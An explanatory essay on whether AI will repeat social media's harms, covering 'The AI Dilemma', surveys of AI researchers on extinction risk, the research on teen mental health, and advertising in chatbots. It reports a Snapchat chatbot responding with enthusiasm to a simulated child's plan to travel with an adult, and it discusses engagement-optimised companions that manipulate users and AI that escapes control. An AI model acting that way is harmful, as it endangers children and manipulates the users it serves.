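# Will AI repeat social media's harms unless it is regulated early?

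## The argument of "The AI Dilemma" and its critics

Since 2023 campaigners, senators and scholars, most of them American, have argued that governments should regulate artificial intelligence (AI) early because they were late to regulate social media. They say a few companies built services for billions of people before legislators understood what the services did, and that by the time the damage was clear, the services were hard to change. The best-known version of the argument is "The AI Dilemma", a talk that Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin gave on 9 March 2023. Harris and Raskin co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a US nonprofit that campaigns against harmful product design, and Harris had been a design ethicist at Google. Both appeared in *The Social Dilemma*, a Netflix documentary about the harms of social media.

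A social media feed is a ranked list. When a user opens the app, the platform's software estimates how likely the user is to watch, like, comment on or share each post it could show, and puts the posts with the highest estimates at the top. The estimates are based on what this user and similar users did before, and every scroll adds to that record. This is engagement optimization, which means designing or training a product to maximize the time and attention users give it. If angry posts keep people scrolling, the ranking will favor them without any engineer deciding that it should.

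Generative AI produces text, images, sound or video instead of ranking what other people have posted. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is first trained to predict missing or upcoming words across a huge body of text. Developers then usually train it further on people's judgments of its answers. The first stage rewards accurate prediction, not keeping people on an app, but a company can add that aim later through the judgments it collects or the product it builds around the model. Whether a chatbot optimizes for engagement therefore depends on the company and the product, whereas a feed of the kind just described is built to do so.

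### The talk

Harris told the podcast The Great Simplification in March 2026 that the talk grew out of phone calls in January 2023, in which people inside AI companies warned him and Raskin that a large jump in capability was coming and that competition between the companies had got out of control. The two interviewed about a hundred people and took the resulting slides to officials and journalists in New York, Washington and San Francisco. According to *The AI Dilemma*, the Center for Humane Technology's web page about the talk, the recording has since drawn 3.6 million views.

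Harris and Raskin opened with three rules of technology. The first is that a new technology creates responsibilities that the law does not yet cover. In their example, Americans had no legal right to privacy until mass-produced cameras led the jurist Louis Brandeis to develop one. The second is that a technology that confers power starts a race. The third is that the race ends in tragedy if the racers do not coordinate, since none of them can stop it alone.

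They then applied the rules to social media, which they called humanity's "first contact" with AI. It used "curation AI", software that only chose which posts people saw. Companies competed for attention in what Harris called a race to the bottom of the brain stem. Harris and Raskin said this race led to addiction, polarization, fake news, shortened attention spans, the sexualization of children and a breakdown of democracy, though nobody had intended these results. They thought it useless to address the harms one at a time, because the race would keep producing new ones.

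"The AI Dilemma" argues that social media's harms have gone unfixed because of "entanglement", meaning that the technology has become so woven into society that it is hard to regulate. Teenagers without an Instagram or Snapchat account lose touch with their friends, journalists need Twitter to promote their work, election campaigns run through the platforms, and the companies are so large that removing one would hurt the world economy. The talk calls generative models "second contact", or "creation AI". Harris argued in March 2023 that they were not yet entangled, which is why the talk is urgent. But ChatGPT had already reached 100 million users in two months, compared with four and a half years for Facebook, and Microsoft had just begun to build it into the Windows 11 taskbar.

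Harris and Raskin ended the talk with requests that were milder than its tone. They wanted to slow the public deployment of large language models but said research could continue. They wanted developers to have to show that a model is safe, as makers of drugs and aircraft do, so that citizens would not have to prove it dangerous. They also passed on two proposals from people they had consulted: "know your customer" checks, which would require developers to know whom they are giving a model to, and liability for developers whose models leak and cause damage. A model that Facebook had released to researchers a couple of weeks earlier had leaked to the message board 4chan within days. Harris and Raskin answered the objection that slowing down would let China take the lead by saying that Chinese developers follow American releases closely, so fewer releases would slow China as well.

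### Two analogies

The comparison with social media takes two forms in the talk, and Harris and Raskin moved between them without marking the change.

In one analogy, the business model carries over, and chatbot companies will compete for users' attachment as social media companies competed for their attention. Raskin called this a "race to intimacy", won by the chatbot that becomes the primary intimate relationship in a person's life. The example was Replika, which offers an AI companion, a chatbot designed or used as a friend, partner or confidant. Raskin also imagined a system that practices persuasion against copies of itself, as the program AlphaGo practiced the board game Go. If this analogy holds, AI products will do harm for the same reason that social media feeds did, and engagement optimization is the thing to watch.

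The other analogy does not depend on the business model. Harris described second contact as "not even optimizing for anything particularly". The danger, in this account, lay in the capabilities themselves and in companies releasing them as fast as they could, before anyone knew they were safe. The harms listed were automated hacking, blackmail, scams that clone a voice from three seconds of audio, and a general loss of the ability to tell what is real. None of these requires a user to spend long hours with a chatbot. The remaining similarity to social media is that competitors feel unable to wait.

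Harris said that companies race to deploy because they are racing for the intimate spot in people's lives. That may be true of a companion app, but a company selling coding tools also has strong reasons to rush. The most disturbing example in the talk shows how hard the two races can be to separate. Snapchat had just put a chatbot at the top of its users' lists of friends. Raskin, posing as a 13-year-old, told it about a planned trip with someone 18 years older, and the chatbot responded with enthusiasm where a sensible adult would have recognized grooming. Putting an always-available companion on a child's phone fits the race to intimacy, but the response was a failure of testing and would have been just as bad from a chatbot not designed to hold attention.

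Nearly all the requests at the end of the talk address the race to release. Slower deployment, proof of safety and customer checks would keep an untested model off the market, but they would do much less about a well-tested chatbot that people find hard to stop using. The two analogies also call for different evidence. One would assess the race to intimacy by looking at how companies train and sell chatbots, and the race to release by looking at what companies knew when they released them.

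### Alarm and accuracy

In Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt argued that the talk, like the earlier film, portrays software as a monster (Harris and Raskin called generative models "Gollem-class AIs", after the clay creature of Jewish folklore) and states causation as fact where the research is inconclusive. The article calls this moral panic, meaning public alarm about a supposed threat that goes well beyond the evidence. Steven Levy had made a similar complaint in Wired's "How to Start an AI Panic" in March 2023. According to The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* (2023), an opinion piece hostile to Harris and Raskin, Levy compared the talk's rhetoric to *The Social Dilemma* and its *Reefer Madness* tone, a reference to the 1930s film about marijuana.

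Some of this criticism is fair. Harris began with the Manhattan Project, and lines such as Raskin's forecast that 2024 would be "the last human election" were not careful. The charge of one-sidedness is weaker. Harris and Raskin said repeatedly that AI's benefits were real, and Raskin works on using AI to decode animal communication. Weiss-Blatt also accepts that deepfakes and cybersecurity risks, two of the talk's main examples, are real problems.

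Harris and Raskin also expected to be asked for a concrete example of harm. Raskin told the audience that the harm would be hard to pin down, just as it is hard to show that a particular post harmed someone in a particular way. This is a reasonable point about diffuse effects, but it also makes the prediction harder to test, which is part of what annoys the critics.

The Center answered a different set of objections in a podcast episode of 11 May, Center for Humane Technology's *AI Myths and Misconceptions* (2023). The hosts took on five beliefs:

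- The good outweighs the bad. They replied that a dysfunctional society may be unable to use the good.
- Only rapid deployment can make AI safe. Testing a system with real people is one thing, they said, and building it into basic infrastructure, where the economy comes to depend on it, is another.
- The West cannot slow down because of China. They thought the race should be to harness AI safely, and that reckless Western deployment was helping China catch up.
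- AI is just a tool. They pointed out that people could already give GPT-4 a goal and let it plan and act by itself.
- The main danger is bad actors. They expected more harm from ordinary use, by companies speeding up activities that already do damage.

The second reply repeats the entanglement argument and is probably the strongest of the five. All five defend slowing down, but none addresses the complaint that the talk got facts wrong.

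That complaint has two main targets. One is the set of abilities that, according to Harris and Raskin, models had acquired without anyone intending it. Past a certain size, they said, models suddenly do arithmetic, or answer questions in Persian after training to answer them only in English. They also said that models could do research-grade chemistry, and that their strategic understanding had gone from a seven-year-old's to a nine-year-old's in eleven months. Weiss-Blatt's rebuttal in Techdirt concerns a similar claim by Google, that one of its models had learned Bengali without training on it. Bengali was in the training data. This doesn't quite refute what the talk said, since Raskin acknowledged that the model had seen many languages and said that only the question-answering was new. But that is less surprising than learning a language without training on it, and "No one knows why" exaggerates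 the surprise. The argument for caution requires only that developers cannot list everything a model can do before they release it. The chemistry claim, if accurate, is an example, since people found the ability after ChatGPT had gone out to 100 million users.

### "Half of AI researchers"

Critics also target Harris's claim, made near the start and end of the talk, that half of AI researchers see a 10% or greater chance that humans go extinct from an inability to control AI. Harris asked whether listeners would board a plane if half the engineers who built it gave it a 10% chance of crashing.

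The number comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, wrote to about 4,271 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine learning conferences, and 738 (17%) replied. To keep the questionnaire short, the group put many questions to only a random subset of respondents. In the question Harris cited, the group asked how probable it was that human inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question had no time limit, and the median answer was 10%. Weiss-Blatt reported in Techdirt that 162 people answered it and 81 of them gave 10% or more.

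The claim is true of 81 of the 162 people who answered, though it uses "extinction" for a somewhat wider category. It may not be true of AI researchers in general. When the journalist Kara Swisher raised the small number of answers, Harris replied, "Don't trust one survey." The Daily Beast reported the exchange and added that weeks later Harris co-wrote a New York Times essay that used the same survey and airplane analogy.

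Critics have made rather too much of the fact that only 162 people answered the question. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, explained in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the number was small because the software assigned questions at random, and that respondents rarely skipped any. A random subset of 162 represents all the respondents to within about eight percentage points either way. The 83% of people contacted who did not reply are a bigger problem, because random assignment does not correct for their absence. Without any assumptions about them, the share of those contacted who would have said 10% or more could be anywhere between about 9% and 91%. Nobody believes either extreme, but narrowing the range requires evidence about who replies.

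The next survey provides some evidence of that kind. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports on a questionnaire from October 2023. The team contacted about 20,000 researchers from six publication venues and received 2,778 replies, or 15%. Their invitation did not mention risk, and they paid people to take part. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace adds that about 95% of those who answered anything reached the end, so few can have quit because of the extinction questions. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median for extinction or disempowerment as the whole group, 5%. This makes it unlikely that the result came from worried researchers volunteering in large numbers. However, Grace defends a median of at least 5%, which is a more modest claim than Harris's.

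On Harris's own claim the larger survey gives mixed support:

| Question | Answers in 2022 | Median in 2022 | Answers in 2023 | Median in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment from inability to control AI | 162 | 10% | 661 | 10% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances | 149 | 5% | 1,321 | 5% |
| The same, within 100 years | not asked | – | 655 | 5% |

The question about loss of control gave the same result as before, with four times as many answers. Grace and colleagues found that between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave a probability of 10% or more, depending on the wording. The top figure must belong to the loss-of-control question, because the other two wordings had medians of 5%, so no more than half of respondents can have answered 10% or more. Harris thus quoted the wording that yields the highest number. That wording is an odd one to rely on,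 because loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route cannot be more probable than extinction from AI overall. AI Impacts pointed this out in 2022 and suggested that noise or a known bias in how people judge detailed scenarios might explain the result.

Such surveys are also limited as evidence because AI researchers have nothing like the crash records that aircraft engineers can use. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI research with no unusual skill at forecasting, and that small changes in wording shifted the answers a good deal. Perhaps two-fifths to half of AI researchers put the risk of something like extinction at 10% or more, but their estimates are guesses. The finding is still striking, but Harris and Raskin's argument about races and entanglement, and their comparison with social media, don't depend on it.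 The statistic concerns dangers like the "AGI apocalypse", in which a self-improving AI escapes control, and they told their audience that they had not come to talk about that.

### Haidt, Schmidt and the Senate

Others reached the same conclusion that spring by somewhat different routes. On 5 May 2023 The Atlantic published *AI Is About to Make Social Media (Much) More Toxic*, an essay by the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt (Haidt and Schmidt, 2023). They were mainly concerned with what generative AI would do to existing social media feeds. Haidt's *AI Will Soon Make Social Media Much More Harmful to Liberal Democracy* listed four threats: more garbage in public conversation, artificial influencers that tailor their persuasion to each person, social media that is more addictive for children, and an advantage for authoritarian governments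 over divided democracies. The threat to children builds on Haidt's view that social media is a major cause of teenage mental illness, which other researchers dispute.

The essay's five reforms were to authenticate all users, including bots; label AI-generated sound and images; make platforms open their data to users, officials and researchers; make platforms liable in some cases for what they promote; and raise the age of "internet adulthood" to 16 and enforce it. Most of these reforms regulate social media, and many people would favor them even if chatbots did not exist. Ravi Iyer, who had worked on Facebook's civic integrity team, agreed with the diagnosis but argued in *Why Haidt and Schmidt's Proposed Social Media Reforms Are Insufficient* that the remedies were too weak. Haidt's summary nevertheless ends with the general lesson that social media spread "with almost no regulation, oversight,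 or liability" and became a disaster, that generative AI is spreading faster, and that we should not "make the same mistake again."

The argument reached Congress eleven days later, on 16 May, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a Senate subcommittee. Its chair, the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, opened with a recording of his cloned voice reading a text written by ChatGPT. He then said that Congress had faced the same choice over social media and had "failed to seize that moment", according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). His proposals went further than those of Harris and Raskin in some respects. He wanted companies to test their systems, disclose known risks and admit independent researchers, and he was ready to ban some uses outright. He also called Section 230, the 1996 law that shields online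 services from liability for what others post, a mistake not to repeat. Axios' *Altman enjoys Hill honeymoon phase* (2023) listed "social media regrets" first among the day's themes.

Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, said it had approved four bills the week before on the abuse of children on social media, a problem that by his reckoning had waited almost two decades for attention. He added that the Senate exists to slow things down. If so, the delay over social media resulted from the Senate's design, and good intentions in 2023 might not be enough to prevent another. Blumenthal repeatedly returned to the comparison with social media at later hearings. In *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*, published by his office, he warned that once AI got loose, it would be "even more difficult to contain than social media".

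Harris was still making the comparison in March 2026, when he told The Great Simplification that social media was a "baby AI" that damaged democracies and young people's mental health while doing only one narrow task. He called for international red lines to stop a race toward AI that nobody can control. In Masters of Scale's *The race no one can win*, Raskin likewise blames the incentives behind the race and says it is not too late to change course.

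### Four premises

Harris, Haidt and Blumenthal differ about which AI harms matter most, but all of them reason from what happened with social media to what governments should do about AI. That inference needs four premises:

1. Social media did serious harm, as opposed to merely spreading while things got worse for other reasons.
2. AI companies face the same pressures that caused the harm, whether these are pressures to capture attention or pressures to release products before anyone knows they are safe.
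3. The harm became hard to undo once social media was entangled with the rest of society.
4. Early rules would have prevented it.

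## Whether social media caused the harm

Researchers have debated whether social media caused harm mainly by arguing about teenagers' mental health. Jonathan Haidt, co-author of the Atlantic essay on AI and social media, believes that smartphones and social media caused an epidemic of mental illness among adolescents, especially girls. Candice Odgers, a developmental psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, who has studied adolescents for more than two decades, believes the research does not support this. Both think the platforms should change. They disagree about whether the platforms explain the rise in mental illness among teenagers, which is harder to show than that the platforms hurt some of them.

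### The "great rewiring"

Haidt argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that social media harmed teenagers. Between about 2010 and 2015, they traded flip phones for smartphones with front-facing cameras and moved their social lives onto apps such as Instagram. Zach Rausch, Haidt's chief researcher, said in *Is teen social media use a crisis or moral panic?* (Greenfield, 2024) that teenagers went from spending very little time on such platforms to four or five hours a day by 2015. Haidt argues that those hours replaced free play and time with friends, and exposed girls in particular to constant comparison, perfectionism and one another's distress. According to Rausch, the share of American teenagers reporting a major depressive episode in the past year has risen by more than 150% since 2010, and emergency room visits for self-harm rose by 188% among girls aged 10 to 14 and by 48% among boys.

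In *The great rewiring*, a review of the book for Nature, Odgers (2024) replied that hundreds of researchers had looked for effects this large and had found "a mix of no, small and mixed associations". Most of the data are correlations. Odgers wrote that studies following teenagers over time suggest reverse causation, in which young people who already have mental health problems use the platforms more, or use them differently. Odgers also cited an analysis of 72 countries that found no consistent relation between the spread of social media and well-being.

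Haidt answered in April 2024, in *Yes, Social Media Really Is a Cause of the Epidemic of Teenage Mental Illness*, by counting studies. Of 22 experiments he and colleagues had collected, 16 found harm from social media or benefits from leaving it. Eight of nine natural experiments, in which researchers exploit an event such as fast internet reaching some regions before others, found the same. Haidt argued that if social media had no effect, chance would also produce many studies in which it improved mental health, and there are hardly any. Andrew Przybylski, who studies technology and behavior at Oxford, called this "vote counting" in Platformer's *Inside the debate over The Anxious Generation*, because three large, careful studies can outweigh 19 weak ones. Przybylski is right that a tally cannot show how big an effect is, but Haidt's point about the direction of the effect still holds unless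 researchers have left many contrary results unpublished.

Haidt's reply was strongest against the other causes Odgers proposed, including economic hardship after the 2008 financial crisis, the opioid epidemic and discrimination. Depression among American teenagers stayed flat for about four years after the crisis began and rose as the economy recovered. Distress rose at about the same time in the Nordic countries, which have few of these problems. Within the United States, depression after 2012 rose faster among better-off teenagers than among those below the poverty line.

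Odgers disagrees with Haidt about international trends. In a later discussion with him, quoted in Techdirt's *Jonathan Haidt's Claims On Kids & Tech Crumble Under Scrutiny*, Odgers cited a 2023 Lancet paper and described generally declining rates across Europe, Canada and Australia. Some of this disagreement may come from the choice of measure, since Haidt's graphs use teenagers' reports of distress and girls' rates of self-harm and suicide. Even ruling out every rival explanation wouldn't show that social media caused all, or even most, of the rise.

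### What a correlation of 0.15 means

Much of the dispute is about effect size, which is how strong a relation is rather than whether it exists. Researchers here usually measure it with the correlation coefficient, r, which is 0 when two things have no straight-line relation and 1 when they rise together in a perfect straight line. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one that goes with variation in the other.

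The skeptics' best-known figure comes from a 2019 analysis by Amy Orben and Przybylski of three surveys covering 355,358 adolescents in the US and the UK. There are many reasonable ways to define well-being and technology use, and a researcher can easily end up with the definitions that give the most striking answer. Orben and Przybylski therefore ran every defensible analysis, or a large sample where there were hundreds of millions, and took the median result. Orben's *Improving Transparency* reports that technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being (an r of about 0.06). According to Cosmos' *Teen screen use as harmful as eating potatoes*, the negative association with well-being was 4.3 times as large for bullying as for technology use, and 2.7 times as large for marijuana use.

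But the 0.4% covers all screen use, including television, and combines boys and girls. In *Why Some Researchers Think I'm Wrong About Social Media and Mental Illness*, Haidt says that he and the psychologist Jean Twenge re-ran the data for girls and social media only and found a correlation of about 0.20. Orben's own 2020 literature review put the correlation for social media at 0.10 to 0.15 for both sexes together. Since the link is usually stronger for girls, Haidt concludes that the two sides agree on a correlation of about 0.15 or more for them.

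Some of the remaining gap depends on what analysts hold constant. In the British survey, Orben found a median coefficient of −0.068 without control variables and −0.005 with controls that included how close teenagers were to their parents. Analysts should hold closeness constant if distant parents make teenagers both unhappy and keen on their phones. But if phones make teenagers and parents less close, holding closeness constant removes part of the harm from the estimate. Analysts can't distinguish these possibilities using a survey taken at one moment.

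Suppose, then, that r is 0.15 and that 15% of girls are depressed. Squaring r gives 0.0225, so social media use explains 2.25% of the variation in distress. Turning r into a difference in risk takes more assumptions:

- Use and distress both follow a bell curve, and average distress rises with use in a straight line.
- A girl counts as depressed if her distress passes a fixed cutoff, which 15% of girls pass.

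Under these assumptions 17.8% of the heavier-using half are depressed, against 12.2% of the lighter-using half. The table also compares girls two standard deviations above and below average use. (A standard deviation, or SD, measures how widely people are spread around the average, and only about one girl in 44 is more than two above it.)

| Correlation | Variation explained | Depressed, lighter half | Depressed, heavier half | Depressed, 2 SD below average use | Depressed, 2 SD above average use |
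|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.063 | 0.4% | 13.8% | 16.2% | 12.2% | 18.1% |
| 0.15 | 2.25% | 12.2% | 17.8% | 8.8% | 22.8% |
| 0.20 | 4% | 11.3% | 18.7% | 7.1% | 25.8% |

So both camps are describing the same data when one says that social media explains about 2% of the variation and the other says that very heavy users have more than twice the risk of very light ones. *A Simple, General Purpose Display of Magnitude of Experimental Effect* (Rosenthal, 1982) gives an older shortcut, which would turn an r of 0.15 into rates of 57.5% and 42.5%. Thompson found that this shortcut badly distorts effects when the rates are far from 50%, as they are for depression.

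None of these numbers shows that social media causes the difference. In *Small correlations can drive large increases in teen depression*, Said (2022) calculates what would happen if it did, using a model much like the one above. A causal correlation of 0.17 raises depression among girls from 13% before social media to 19% with it, which is a good answer to the claim that small correlations cannot matter. However, the model extends the straight line down to zero use, and Twenge's own paper, *Increases in Depression, Self-Harm, and Suicide Among U.S. Adolescents After 2012*, notes that teenagers who use no digital technology are often slightly worse off than light users. The model also yields a rise of about 50%, which matched the data Said was using but is far below the 150% that Rausch cites.

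### Which comes first

Haidt thinks social pressure and addictive design pull girls into heavy use, which makes some of them ill. Odgers thinks teenagers go online more when they are already anxious or depressed. Other factors may also cause both heavy use and poor mental health. In the newsletter Grimoire Manor, a researcher who analyzed data on thousands of young people in the UK attributes the weak correlations in that data to such factors, saying that stressed teenagers turn to social media to cope.

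Longitudinal studies follow the same people over time, so they can at least show which change tends to come first. *Does Social Media Use at One Time Predict Teen Depression at a Later Time?*, published in Haidt's newsletter After Babel, reviews six of them. The best evidence for Odgers's view is a study of 597 Canadian pupils, in which girls' depression predicted their social media use a year later, but not the reverse. A six-year study of 2,891 Finnish adolescents had a similar result, but it measured how actively they posted and chatted, not how many hours they spent on social media.

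Other studies in the review favor Haidt. Among 6,595 American adolescents, those who used social media for more than three hours a day were 60% more likely than non-users to develop symptoms such as anxiety and depression, after adjustment for their earlier mental health. Nagata and colleagues (2025) analyzed a US study that has tracked more than 10,000 children from the age of 9 or 10. When children's use rose above their own average, their depressive symptoms tended to be higher a year later (standardized coefficients of 0.07 and 0.09), but symptoms did not predict later use. After Babel slightly overstates its case by counting three studies as showing that social media use predicts later depression, since one of them tested only whether depression predicts later use.

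Even so, the 2025 results make Odgers's statement in Nature look too strong, though Odgers has not retreated from it. A TED talk Odgers gave, released in June 2026, drew on studies of thousands of 10- to 14-year-olds, begun in 2008. According to Platformer's *Why social media bans are gaining steam*, the studies found that depressed girls use social media more, but their use doesn't seem to predict later depression. Haidt accepts that some studies find depression comes first and that others find influence in both directions. If the influence does run both ways, social media would still be doing harm.

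An average can also hide opposite reactions. For *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent* (2020), Beyens, Pouwels and colleagues questioned adolescents six times a day for a week. After passive use, 46% felt better, 44% felt no different and 10% felt worse. The study measured momentary moods rather than illness, but a product that harmed one teenager in ten could easily show a tiny average effect.

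### Experiments on people and on colleges

Random assignment removes the problem of whether social media use or poor well-being came first. In a 2020 experiment that Haidt cites, Hunt Allcott and colleagues randomly assigned 2,743 adults either to deactivate Facebook for a month or to keep it, and those who deactivated it reported better well-being. In a much larger study, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 US election. They paid a randomly chosen 27% to stay off the platform for six weeks and the rest for one week.

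The longer break from Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations (SD). The gain for Instagram was 0.041 SD, but it was no longer statistically significant after the team adjusted for testing many outcomes. For comparison, the average psychological intervention in one meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of others) improved emotional state by 0.27 SD. A different index of young people's emotional state fell by 0.37 SD between 2008 and 2022. If the Instagram estimate applied to that whole generation, it would account for about a ninth of the fall.

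The experiment's results may not apply to minors, because the participants were all adults. The Instagram effect also appeared to come mainly from women under 25. People who left Instagram spent the time on other apps, so the experiment compared using Instagram with using those apps, not with being offline. Allcott and colleagues also applied standard non-experimental methods to their own data and got estimates that were wrong in unpredictable directions, which is a reason to distrust the correlations both sides cite.

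A 2024 meta-analysis of 27 experiments by the psychologist Christopher Ferguson found an average effect of about 0.09 SD in the direction of harm, which he could not distinguish from zero. Haidt and Rausch then sorted the experiments by length. Breaks from social media of less than a week tended to do nothing or make people feel worse, which they attribute to withdrawal, while longer breaks tended to help. This is plausible, but they chose where to divide the experiments after the results were known. With a far larger sample, Allcott and colleagues detected a Facebook effect no larger than Ferguson's average, so his result doesn't show that the effect is zero.

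All these experiments take individuals off a platform while everyone around them stays on. Haidt describes a trap in which each girl might be worse off if she quit Instagram alone, although all girls would be better off if everyone quit. Suppose social media harmed a school class because its members stopped meeting in the afternoons. If one girl deletes the app for an experiment, the meetings do not resume, and she loses touch with the group online. Comparing her with her classmates would show no benefit from leaving, even though the app had harmed them all.

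Researchers can measure such effects only when whole communities gain or lose social media together. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) studied Facebook's staged opening to US colleges between 2004 and 2006. Using the dates for 775 colleges, they compared changes in students' mental health at colleges that had just received Facebook with changes at colleges where access had not changed. Facebook's arrival worsened mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, equivalent to a 2-percentage-point increase in depression from a base of 25%. Under what they call relatively strong assumptions, Facebook's arrival accounts for about 24% of the increase in severe depression among college students over two decades.

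This is probably the best single piece of evidence for the first premise, but it does not fit Harris and Raskin's version well. Facebook had no news feed in those years, which suggests that social media did harm before it had a feed that optimized for engagement. Braghieri and colleagues think the most likely mechanism is unfavorable comparison with other students, because the effect was larger for those who lived off campus or did not belong to a fraternity or sorority. The effect on whole colleges was also not much larger than the effects on individuals, though the people and the product were different.

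### Bans

Governments are acting before researchers agree. Platformer lists Australia, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, France, the United Kingdom, Denmark and Slovenia among the countries that have enacted or are preparing limits on children's use of social media, typically with a minimum age of 15 or 16. In the TED talk, Odgers objected that no study has tested whether removing social media improves teenagers' mental health. The large deactivation experiments excluded minors, so they did not test this.

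Australia's ban on accounts for under-16s took effect in December 2025. *Stop blaming the phone*, an account of the talk published by Odgers's university, UC Irvine, mentions early Australian evidence that such restrictions let the companies avoid responsibility, and adds that teenagers get better at working around the rules. Evasion is evidence about how well the ban is enforced, but it doesn't show whether the teenagers who do stay off the platforms feel better.

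Evidence on other restrictions is also limited. Platformer reports that when South Korea blocked under-16s from online games late at night, they slept only 1.5 minutes longer. Haidt cites several studies in which mental health improved and bullying fell after schools went phone-free, while Ferguson told Platformer that there was no empirical evidence that phone-free schools help. Haidt argues that even if these measures are mistaken, they would do little harm and be easy to reverse. Odgers disagrees that the harm would be small, because some teenagers go online to escape adults who are harming them at home.

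### Feeds and polarization

Harris and Raskin also blamed feeds for polarization, but experiments testing this have had mixed results. The 2020 deactivation study was part of a larger election project run by academics and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. In the same project, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave users a chronological feed instead of a ranked one for three months. The users spent less time on the platforms, but their polarization did not measurably change. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut what Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third and also found no change in attitudes. In 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues did find a change when they re-ranked the X feeds of about 1,200 people for ten days. Those who saw fewer hostile partisan posts warmed to the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. So what a feed promotes can affect how people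 feel about their political opponents, at least briefly. None of these experiments can show what a decade of ranked feeds did to a country, because they did not change everyone else's feeds or the politicians who cater to those feeds.

### What would move the two sides

Haidt and Odgers agree that sadness and anxiety have risen among American teenagers, and that those with poor mental health use social media somewhat more on average. Odgers supports stricter content moderation and wants companies to consider users' ages in their designs. Rausch told Greenfield that Haidt's team may be "somewhat wrong" about how much of the change social media explains.

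They also apply different standards of proof. Haidt says that skeptics demand proof beyond a reasonable doubt, when a decision about a product's safety requires only a preponderance of the evidence. By that lower standard, social media appears to have worsened some young people's mental health. But even by that standard, the evidence does not yet show that it caused most of the rise, because the best experimental estimates are several times too small to explain it and the group effects that might make up the difference are mostly unmeasured.

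The premise that social media caused harm may hold even if social media doesn't explain a national trend. Platformer criticized Odgers's talk for passing over the direct harms on these platforms, and Rausch points to the rise in sextortion, in which criminals coerce teenagers into sending explicit photos. Rausch notes that when a children's product kills 50 children a year, regulators withdraw it without first asking whether it explains a national trend.

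The most useful study of the larger claim would randomize whole peer groups. In 2023 Haidt proposed that states or school districts randomly assign some middle schools to go phone-free. To test the full theory, such a trial would also have to keep pupils off social media at home, probably for a year or more. Rausch thinks it would be unethical to run the ideal version, which would assign children to different kinds of childhood. National bans may be the next best test. Because countries are adopting them at different times, researchers could run the Facebook college study in reverse, comparing teenagers who have lost access with those who have not. If use fell sharply but girls' depression and self-harm did not, Haidt could no longer appeal to group effects. Odgers would struggle to maintain that social media was not a major cause if all three fell together in country after country.

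## Whether AI products are following the same path

A social media company earns more the longer people stay, because each extra minute in the feed makes room for another ad and costs the company very little. A chatbot subscriber, by contrast, pays the same monthly fee for ten questions or a thousand, and every answer uses computing power, so a heavy user can be less profitable than a light one. The company needs people to renew, but it earns nothing extra from an idle hour of chat. If all chatbots made money this way, the pressure to capture attention would be much weaker in AI than in social media, and the second premise would have to rest on the race to release products.

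### Advertising reaches the chatbots

Most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing for it, and OpenAI has begun to show them ads. It announced the plan in January 2026 in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*. Under the plan, labeled ads would appear below answers on the free tier and on Go, an $8-a-month subscription. Advertisers would not see conversations or influence answers. OpenAI would not show ads to users who said they were under 18 or whom its software classified as under 18, or next to conversations about health, mental health or politics.

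ChatGPT's advertising business grew quickly after its launch in February. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put annualized ad revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at $1 billion by the end of August. According to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*, the number of advertisers rose from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 in October. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported that by then the ads ran in 89 countries and ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users. In early December, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said annualized ad revenue was $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, though EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) cautions that the second figure may reflect a seasonal peak.

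These are still small sums for OpenAI. Its total annualized revenue was about $50 billion in October (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, Axios), so ads bring in roughly 4% to 6% of it, whereas Meta gets nearly all its revenue from ads. The $3 billion is about $2.50 a year for each weekly ChatGPT user, while Meta earned nearly $50 for each daily user in 2024. That gap could mean that OpenAI does not depend on attention, or that it could earn much more by trying harder. John Battelle, who wrote a history of Google's early years, argues in *Comparing OpenAI's Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth* (2026) that OpenAI's situation is different from theirs, but that it hopes for a similar result.

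Other companies are moving in the same direction. Microsoft had ads in its Copilot chatbot before OpenAI had them in ChatGPT, according to Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* (2026). Google runs ads in its search engine's AI answers. In the shopping data reported in *Ads In Google AI Answers Concentrate In Apparel & Electronics* (Southern, 2026), these were mostly for clothing and electronics. *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni* (Dosi, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind job listing that suggests ads based on users' conversations will come to the Gemini chatbot too.

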